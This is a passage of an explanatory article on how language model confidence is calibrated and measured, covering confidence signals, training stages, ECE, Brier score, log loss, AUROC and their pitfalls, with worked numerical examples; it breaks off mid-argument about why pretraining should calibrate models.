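# Calibration of language model confidence and how training affects it

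## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is correct. About 80% of the answers it holds with 80% confidence should be correct, and about 30% of those it holds with 30% confidence. The idea comes from weather forecasting and is older than machine learning.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) defines calibration this way, using a 30% forecast as its example. Checking this requires a long run of days, because one dry day after a 70% forecast proves nothing, but not knowledge of the "true" probability of rain on a particular day, which Dawid doubted had much practical meaning. Calibration is also a rather weak test. Where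 it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every evening passes, even though the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this condition for classifiers, so that, for example, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. A calibrated model need not be accurate. A model that gets 40% of questions right is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 0.4 each time, while one that gets 95% right with a confidence of 1.0 each time is not. Calibration also depends on the set of questions, so a model may well be calibrated on trivia and far off on algebra.

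Calibration matters most when somebody has to decide whether to rely on an answer. Suppose acting on a wrong answer causes a loss of 4 and ignoring a right one causes a loss of 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) from acting on it and p from ignoring it, so acting is better when p is above 0.8. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule, in which the threshold depends only on the two losses. The rule is unreliable when the confidence is miscalibrated. If answers given with 0.8 confidence are right only 60% of the time, a user who acts on them has an average loss of 1.6, compared with 0.6 for ignoring them.

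Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, similarly argue that if two models are both right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence drops on its errors is much more useful. They attribute this to calibration, which is only partly right. A model with a confidence of 0.9 on every answer would also be calibrated, like the forecaster with the constant 30%, but its confidence would not help identify errors. Useful confidence has to vary with the answers as well as match their accuracy on average.

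### The reliability diagram

The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. For example, a thousand answers, each with a confidence and a mark for right or wrong, can be sorted by confidence into ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Bins are necessary because few answers share exactly the same confidence. Each bin becomes one dot, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every dot lies on the diagonal.

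Suppose the dot for the top bin is at 0.95 across and 0.70 up. It lies below the diagonal, which shows overconfidence, because the model's confidence in those answers exceeds their accuracy. A dot at 0.35 across and 0.50 up lies above the diagonal, which shows underconfidence. One model can show both in different bins. The terms have a slightly different meaning for forecasts of a yes-or-no event. Silva Filho and colleagues call such forecasts overconfident when their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, so a 5% forecast of rain is overconfident if it rains 20% of the time, even though its dot lies above the diagonal.

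Guo and colleagues' best-known diagrams compare two image classifiers on the same images. For a small five-layer network of a 1990s design, accuracy roughly matched confidence across the bins. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues also warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may rest on only a few answers. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of rain forecasts from 1920 that shows the problem. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, but the figure would have been 40% if two of those rainy days had been dry. A common one-number summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

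### The chosen answer and the full list of options

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and assigns 0.6 to Canberra, 0.3 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne. The definition above, called confidence calibration, covers only the 0.6, the model's confidence in its chosen answer. Full calibration covers all three probabilities. Over all questions where the model splits its probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first option should be right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. If the real shares were 60%, 10% and 30%, the model would be confidence-calibrated on these questions but not fully calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues also describe an intermediate version, classwise calibration, which checks the probabilities for each option separately.

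Full calibration is hard to check because few questions share the same set of probabilities. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) puts the practical limit at about four or five options. This is one reason confidence calibration is the most common form, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. The same review notes that this weaker test is not enough when a decision depends on a less likely but dangerous outcome. For example, a doctor who must rule out the second diagnosis on a list needs to know whether the 10% probability given for it is accurate.

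### Four ways to read confidence from a language model

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. A language model instead uses the text so far to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has no fixed list of answers and no single built-in number for how sure it is.

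The most direct reading is token confidence, taken from these probabilities. Suppose the model splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", and assigns 0.80 to the first piece after the question and 0.95 to the second piece after the first. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.76. In general, for an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

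The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. A ten-token answer with probability 0.9 at every token has a product of about 0.35. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. This gives 0.9 for the ten-token answer and 0.87 for "Canberra", but the root is no longer the probability of any particular event. Kim and Kang (2026) similarly caution in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, which a token score need not be.

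The second reading is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues used in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) to have models evaluate their own answers. The prompt contains the question, the proposed answer "Canberra" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The researcher then reads the probability of the token for "True". Suppose the model gives 0.66 to A, 0.22 to B and the rest to other tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) would use 0.66, while *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) divides it by the sum of the two probabilities, which gives 0.75.

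Sampled agreement measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer when asked the question repeatedly. The software samples the replies at temperature 1, meaning that it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If seven of ten replies are Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. The method works even when a company does not release its model's token probabilities, so *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used it for ChatGPT and Claude. Ten samples can only measure confidence in steps of 0.1, but doubling the number did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's calibration in the paper's tests.

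Finally, stated confidence is the number from 0 to 100, or the phrase, that a model writes when the prompt asks how confident it is. Tian and colleagues offered a list of phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" and turned each into a probability in two ways, using a survey of how 123 people read such phrases and using the accuracy of the answers that came with each phrase on a separate set of questions. The model generates a stated "90%" token by token, as it does the word "Canberra", and nothing in that mechanism ties the stated number to the 0.76, the 0.75 or the 0.7.

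### Why one model can be calibrated on one signal and not on another

The four numbers measure different things, so training can change one without changing the others. Token confidence measures how likely the model is to produce one exact string. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a given answer being correct, while sampled agreement measures how similar the model's answers are across samples. Stated confidence reflects which number tends to follow in similar text.

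Kadavath and colleagues found that a 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also asked the same model for P(True), the probability that its own answer was correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, these values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding worked examples improved their calibration.

Two later studies of OpenAI models had opposite results on whether stated confidence or agreement among sampled answers is closer to accuracy. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models each short factual question 100 times. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the frequency of the most common answer was roughly equal to its accuracy. Stated confidence was well above accuracy in every model they tested. A year earlier, Tian and colleagues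 had found that ChatGPT's stated confidence was closer to accuracy than sampled agreement was. The table gives their calibration errors (lower is better) on trivia, science exam questions and questions built around common misconceptions.

| Signal from ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
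| Stated number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated phrase, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

The models, questions and prompts all differ between the two studies, so neither shows which signal is better in general, and probably none is. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals on five small Qwen2.5 models. They found that stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because it clustered near the models' average accuracy, as with the constant forecaster. Sampled agreement had the larger calibration error, but about twice the power to separate right answers from wrong ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with gpt-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. The best signal depended on the metric, and the sample was too small to separate the signals.

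The same confidence signal for the same answer can be too low or too high relative to accuracy, depending on the prompt. Kim and Kang fixed the answers of five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer when they measured its token confidence. After the question alone, token confidence averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Saying only that a model "is overconfident" therefore leaves out which signal, prompt and questions were used.

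There is little evidence on how well calibrated the newest commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Which wordings count as the same answer

When a question has no list of options, the model spreads its probability over many ways to write the same answer. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, it gives "Canberra" 0.4, "It's Canberra" 0.2, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 0.1 and "Sydney" 0.3. The most likely string has a probability of 0.4, but the probability that the reply names Canberra is 0.7. Comparing the 0.4 with accuracy would make the model look underconfident only because the correct answer can be phrased in several ways.

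A model can word the same open-ended answer in many ways, so measuring its confidence requires a rule for grouping equivalent wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define this rule as a function that maps each string to a class of equivalent answers. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings, and the model's confidence is the probability of the largest class. They estimate these probabilities by sampling responses, having a second language model reduce each one to a short answer, and counting how often each short answer appears. Wei and colleagues matched strings, a stricter rule that can treat different wordings of one answer as separate answers. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether two answers were equivalent. Lettered options avoid the problem because each option is a single token,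 and Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial that the model had the options in its prompt.

Measuring calibration also requires a rule for deciding which answers count as correct. When Kim and Kang graded the same models' answers by exact match instead of a lenient comparison with the reference answer, measured accuracy fell by 0.106 on average across 15 combinations of model and question set. A strict grader can make a model look overconfident by marking correct answers wrong, such as "Canberra, ACT" when the reference answer is "Canberra".

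### The training stages

How well any of these signals matches accuracy depends heavily on the model's training. Most current models go through several training stages, and each rewards something different.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model. Developers adjust the model to raise the probability it assigns to each actual next token in a very large body of text. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected penalty is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If "The capital of Australia is" continued with "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" once, the best probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1. The model learns to match frequencies in the text, so a mistake that many people write down also gets a high probability.

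In instruction tuning, developers train the base model on requests paired with good responses. The training penalty is usually the same as in pretraining, but the text is far narrower, and a request often comes with a single response rather than the range found in pretraining text. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, including questions about its confidence. Base models often answer those questions badly. Ghosh and colleagues could not test one of their hypotheses because the base model's stated confidence was degenerate.

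Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Tian and colleagues point out that this favors concentrating probability on the preferred answer over matching how often each answer is right. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, and the reward model scores Canberra higher. The average reward is highest when the model answers Canberra with probability 1. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it.

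Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests. In the simplest version, a correct output gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and the model's confidence has no effect unless the developers include it in the reward calculation.

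## How is calibration measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 26 are correct. The model is overconfident in the first group, where accuracy is 75%, and slightly underconfident in the second, where it is 65%. Researchers usually summarize such results with the expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score, the log loss or the AUROC. These measure different things and can rank the same models differently.

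### Four scores for the same answers

In symbols, ECE is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of answers, and n_b, acc_b and conf_b are the size, accuracy and average confidence of bin b. With ten bins the two groups fall into separate bins, so ECE is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.6| = 0.11.

Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that ECE also limits how much a user can lose by taking the confidences at face value instead of making the best possible use of them. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, this loss is at most twice the ECE. In the earlier decision problem, the user loses 4 by acting on a wrong answer and 1 by ignoring a right one, and acts when confidence is above 0.8. The user therefore acts on the 60 answers at 0.9 and loses an average of 1.00 on each, whereas ignoring them would have lost an average of 0.75.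 Averaged over all 100 answers, the loss from miscalibration is 0.15 per answer, compared with a bound of 0.88 after rescaling to these losses.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A correct answer at 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The average over the 100 answers is 0.218. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected contribution is

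p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. (Developers can also use such rules as training rewards, a separate topic.)

Log loss is another proper scoring rule:

Log loss = −(1/n) × Σ_i [y_i ln c_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − c_i)]

It is 0.654 for the 100 answers. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer adds 2.3 to the log loss sum at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. At a confidence of 1 it adds infinity, which makes the average infinite, while the same answer adds 1 to the Brier sum.

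AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Pairing each of the 71 correct answers with each of the 29 wrong ones gives 2,059 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 630 pairs and ties in 1,039. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.56, slightly better than chance. Discarding the 40 least confident answers would raise accuracy only from 71% to 75%. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would still be 0.56 if the model halved all of them.

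### How a constant forecaster can win

A forecaster who knew only that the model is right 71% of the time could give every answer a confidence of 0.71. The table compares this forecaster with the original model and with a corrected version that sets the confidence for each group to that group's actual accuracy.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
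| 0.9 and 0.6 (the model) | 0.11 | 0.2180 | 0.654 | 0.56 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 (constant) | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.602 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.65 (corrected) | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.596 | 0.56 |

The constant forecaster beats the original model on every measure except AUROC. The corrected model ties with the constant forecaster on ECE and with the original model on AUROC. It beats both only on the Brier score and the log loss.

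The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that explains the Brier scores. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, then

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ_b (n_b / n)(conf_b − acc_b)², the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better. It is 0.0145 for the model.
- Resolution is Σ_b (n_b / n)(acc_b − acc)², where acc is the overall accuracy. It is high when the bins differ a lot in accuracy, and here it is 0.0024.
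- Uncertainty is acc(1 − acc), or 0.2059. It depends only on the model's accuracy and equals the Brier score of the constant forecaster.

The model loses 0.0145 through miscalibration and gains only 0.0024 by distinguishing better answers from worse ones, so it scores worse than the constant. A proper scoring rule counts both effects, so informative confidence can score worse than uninformative confidence if it is miscalibrated enough.

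Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the constant forecaster on a real image classifier with 1,000 classes. They estimated the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that estimate as the confidence for each of 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than any of the three standard correction methods achieved, and accuracy stayed at 85%. However, the log loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275. Part of that increase has little to do with the chosen answer, because these scores covered all 1,000 classes and the constant forecaster split the remaining probability evenly among the other 999. Still, the constant forecaster would have looked like the best method in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, and Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that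 reported little else.

A method's ranking can also differ between ECE and other metrics even when nobody designed the method to exploit ECE. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a way to calibrate groups of classifiers, compares it with a simpler method that calibrates each classifier before averaging them. The simpler method ranked second overall on the other metrics but was among the worst on ECE.

### Bins and sample size

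The ECE of 0.11 depends on the bins. If a single bin covered confidences from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.71. ECE would then be only 0.07, because the underconfidence at 0.6 would cancel part of the overconfidence at 0.9. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that such cancellation can lower ECE without improving calibration.

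With unlimited data, binning can make calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves this, and also proves that for any set of bins there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In that case the model is far overconfident on half of each bin and far underconfident on the other half, so the errors cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma also measured an image classifier after correcting its confidences. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

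Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gave 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 40 a confidence of 0.6. It would rarely get exactly 54 of the first group and 24 of the second right, and since ECE counts every deviation as positive, its average ECE would be about 0.04 instead of 0. More bins make this worse because each one holds fewer answers. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with a known calibration error and found that the upward bias was largest for the perfectly calibrated ones and that the best number of bins grew with the sample size.

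One remedy is to subtract the expected noise. The accuracy measured in a bin has a variance of about acc_b(1 − acc_b)/n_b, which inflates the squared gap by that amount on average. A debiased estimator from meteorology, which Kumar and colleagues analyze, removes it:

Σ_b (n_b / n) × [(conf_b − acc_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b)/(n_b − 1)]

This lowers the squared calibration error for the 100 answers from 0.0145 to 0.0103. The 0.6 group's contribution becomes slightly negative because a gap of 0.05 among 40 answers is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. Kumar and colleagues prove that with B bins, the number of answers needed is proportional to √B for the debiased estimator and to B for the ordinary one. The proof covers squared gaps. For the absolute gaps in ECE, they offer a correction that worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee.

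Another remedy is to give each bin the same number of answers. With bins of equal width, most answers from a confident model land in the top one or two, and the rest are nearly empty, so their estimates are noisy. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tested. Nixon and colleagues found that equal-mass bins also made the ranking of correction methods less sensitive to the number of bins.

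Roelofs and colleagues also propose a "sweep" estimator, which increases the number of equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for classifiers trained to maximize the probability of the right label, but it isn't guaranteed to hold when a chatbot states its own confidence as a number.

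No estimator makes up for a very small sample. In the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting a calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 0.10. A confidence interval shows how imprecise an estimate is. Researchers usually compute one with the bootstrap. They resample the questions with replacement and recompute the score, often 1,000 times, then take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two models or signals, Kim and Kang use a paired version that draws the same questions for both, so that differences in question difficulty largely cancel. The bootstrap measures random variation but does not remove the upward bias of ECE.

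These problems matter most when the differences are small. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of two language models with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins, and with each, both models were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English. With 10 or more bins, one model's non-English ECE stayed between 0.228 and 0.233. Kim and Kang found that changing the ECE estimator moved the gap between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027, about a tenth of the effect of changing the text before the answer. But the choice of bins alone could produce a difference of 0.01 between two models.

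### Tiny shifts and round numbers

ECE can also jump when the confidences barely change. Suppose the constant forecaster's confidence changes from 0.71 to 0.711 for the 71 correct answers and to 0.709 for the 29 wrong ones. If each value has its own bin, the accuracies are 100% and 0%, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.41. With ten bins of equal width, both values share a bin and ECE stays close to 0. Gopalan and Hu describe a similar case with confidences just above and below one half, where the binned error switches between zero and almost one half depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

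Gopalan and Hu regard this as a serious defect, since changing the confidences by 0.001 would make them perfectly calibrated again. ECE has some merit here, because the shifted values separate right from wrong answers perfectly, raising AUROC from 0.5 to 1. But a user who reads 0.71 in both cases gets none of that information, so the small error is more sensible for that user.

Smooth ECE removes the jumps. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a bell-shaped curve K of width σ, which spreads the error of each answer over nearby confidences t:

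smECE_σ = ∫ |(1/n) × Σ_i K_σ(t, c_i)(y_i − c_i)| dt

Widening the curve lowers the value or leaves it unchanged, because more errors of opposite sign overlap and cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width at which the result equals the width, so the user doesn't have to set it. For the 100 answers this gives about 0.10, slightly below the ordinary ECE, because the curves for the two groups overlap a little. They also prove that smooth ECE lies between d/2 and 2√d, where d is the distance to calibration, or how far the confidences would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated.

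In one demonstration, shifting the confidences of a nearly calibrated forecaster by at most 0.05 raised its 20-bin ECE from 0.06 to 0.31 but hardly changed its smooth ECE. Nakkiran and colleagues used smooth ECE for language models but fixed the smoothing width at 0.05. This makes the values easier to compare with older results from bins of that width, but slightly weakens the measure's guarantees.

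When models state their confidence, they often repeat a few round numbers such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, so ECE can depend on whether 0.9 goes in the bin below or the bin above. Suppose the model had given the second group of 40 answers a confidence of 0.85 and got 38 right. If 0.9 counts as the top of the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the two groups share a bin, their errors partly cancel, and ECE is 0.05. If 0.9 counts as the bottom of the next bin, ECE is 0.13.

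Equal-mass bins don't solve the problem here, because ten bins of ten answers would split the 60 identical values of 0.9 among six bins, and the score would depend on the arbitrary order of the answers. It is simpler to give each distinct value its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this for forecasters who use only a few values, such as Finnish meteorologists who gave the chance of rain in multiples of 10%.

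### The chosen answer or every option

Scores also depend on whether the researcher checks only the chosen answer or every option. In the earlier example, a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three options, which are correct 60, 10 and 30 times in 100. The chosen answer has an ECE of 0, but the gaps between probability and accuracy across the three options are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.13 on average. The Brier score is 0.24 for the chosen answer and 0.62 summed over all three options. If the second and third options were instead correct 30 and 10 times in 100, matching their probabilities, the chosen-answer score would stay at 0.24 and the summed score would fall to 0.54. Two papers that report a "Brier score" may therefore be using different scales.

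Checking every option matters more when the first choice is often wrong. Nixon and colleagues added errors to the labels of a training set, which made the resulting models less confident and their second and third choices right more often. ECE for the chosen answer then became a worse measure of calibration across all the options. But an average over all options can also mislead. With 1,000 options, nearly all the probabilities and their errors are close to zero, so the average hides the few errors that matter. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

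Even for the chosen answer, errors can cancel between classes. When Nixon and colleagues applied a standard correction to a classifier of everyday photographs, ordinary ECE fell 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. The error fell only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181, when they computed it separately for each class and then averaged the results.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95. The first is right 95% of the time and has an ECE of 0, while the second is right 70% of the time and has an ECE of 0.25. Their ECEs differ only because their accuracies do, and neither model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives highly accurate models a misleadingly low ECE. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where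 Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that, for language models answering science questions, ECE mostly reflects accuracy when confidences collapse into a narrow range or into values near 0 and 1.

When a model's accuracy rises and its confidences stay the same, ECE falls if the model is overconfident and rises if it is underconfident. A newer model may therefore have a lower ECE than its predecessor only because it is more accurate. Comparisons before and after a stage of training have the same problem, since training usually changes accuracy too.

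The Brier score also depends on accuracy in another way, through the uncertainty term, which is largest at 50% accuracy and close to zero when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A model that is right 5% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.45 is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.40. Yet its Brier score is 0.2075, better than the 0.218 of the model with 100 answers. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports a similar case, a Llama 3 model whose accuracy collapsed on questions in Chinese. Its ECE there was 0.42, the worst of any language, but its Brier score was nearly the best among the languages other than English. The paper advises against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance.

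Weather forecasters have a partial remedy, the Brier skill score, which compares a forecaster with the constant one of the same accuracy:

Skill = 1 − Brier / (acc(1 − acc))

A score of 0 means the model does no better than the constant. The model with 100 answers scores −0.06, its corrected version 0.01, and the model that is right 5% of the time −3.4. AUROC also helps, since it does not depend directly on the share of correct answers. But models make different mistakes, and a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, so equal AUROCs don't show that two models are equally good at judging the same questions.

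### What a trustworthy report states

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and every major leaderboard to have a column for it. If that column held only ECE, a developer could rank first by giving every answer the same confidence, close to the model's expected accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper scoring rule alongside any calibration error, and Kim and Kang recommend adding a ranking measure such as AUROC.

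Calibration scores mean little unless researchers describe how they measured them. A good report specifies the confidence signal, the full prompt and the rule for marking answers correct, all of which can change the result. It also specifies whether the scores cover the chosen answer or every option, and includes the number of questions, the accuracy, the ECE estimator and its bins. A reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin shows whether the confidences cluster at a few values. Kim and Kang recommend calling one signal better than another only where the confidence intervals support it.

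For the 100 answers, such a report would give an accuracy of 71%, an ECE of 0.11 with ten equal-width bins, a Brier score of 0.218 (compared with 0.206 for the constant forecaster), and an AUROC of 0.56. At a confidence of 0.9, the model is overconfident by 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.26, which supports a claim of overconfidence. At 0.6, it is underconfident by 0.05, but the interval runs from 0.20 underconfident to 0.10 overconfident, so the data don't support a claim in either direction.

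## Are pretrained models calibrated, and why?

Base models are usually well calibrated when they answer short questions directly. In 2017 there was good reason to expect poor calibration, because the most accurate image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, and language models are also neural networks trained to minimize log loss.

### Overconfident image classifiers

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was far more overconfident than a small one of a 1990s design. To look for the cause, they varied how they built and trained such networks. ECE grew substantially as the networks got deeper or wider. It also grew when they added batch normalization, which stabilizes the signals inside a network during training, and when they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the amount that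 gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have proved causation.

The proposed explanation starts from the training loss. An image that the network classifies correctly with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and one with 0.99 adds only 0.010. Once a large network gets nearly every training image right, it can lower the loss further by becoming more confident. That confidence is too high for new images, which the network classifies less accurately. In one run, the log loss on test images got worse late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so someone judging by accuracy alone would have continued training.

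In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that recent, highly accurate image models were not generally worse calibrated than older ones. Two newer designs, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were among the best calibrated, even on images unlike their training data. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the differences between model families, which suggested that architecture also mattered. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) comments that calibration is also closely related to overfitting.

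Nakkiran and colleagues similarly attribute the difference in calibration between classifiers and language models to when developers stop training. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while classifier developers often continue because accuracy is still improving. This explanation fits Guo and colleagues' training run but doesn't account for why architecture mattered so much in the later study.

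Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, and Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied calibration in language models. Kadavath and colleagues summarize this early work as typically finding that predictions needed adjusting before they were well calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared standard and large versions of models such as RoBERTa after further training on specific tasks. The large versions were better calibrated on data from a new source, but slightly worse on familiar data in all but one case. These models had at most a few hundred million parameters and had been further trained as classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about large models trained only to predict text.

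### Lettered options and the model's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on questions with lettered options. The questions included every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, along with exam questions and logic problems. In almost all cases ECE fell as the models got larger, and it fell further when the prompt contained five worked examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on logic problems they found difficult. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the good results did not come only from easy tasks.

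Seeing the options helped the model because it only had to compare them. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't fix this. The model did better when it was given a single answer, either the correct one or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether it was true. It was then well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

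Models had more trouble judging their own answers with P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues tested on trivia, missing words, arithmetic, math word problems and programming. A model's wrong answers are ones it gave enough probability to produce, and models of every size were better at telling right from wrong among answers from smaller models. Models did better when they were shown five of their own answers to the question before being asked about one of them. If "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice in a list of guesses at the third US president, for instance, the model can compare "James Monroe" with it. The gain was clear on short answers and smaller on programs and worked solutions.

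The worked examples improved the calibration of P(True) more than its AUROC. They mostly corrected how high or low the confidences were, since the models could already tell many right answers from wrong ones. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size.

### Why training on text should calibrate a model

The log loss gives a reason to expect calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple version of the argument, which uses the set A of all texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. If the model puts 0.7 of its total probability on A, but only 0.6 of real texts belong to A, then the gap, which the paper calls δ, is 0.1.

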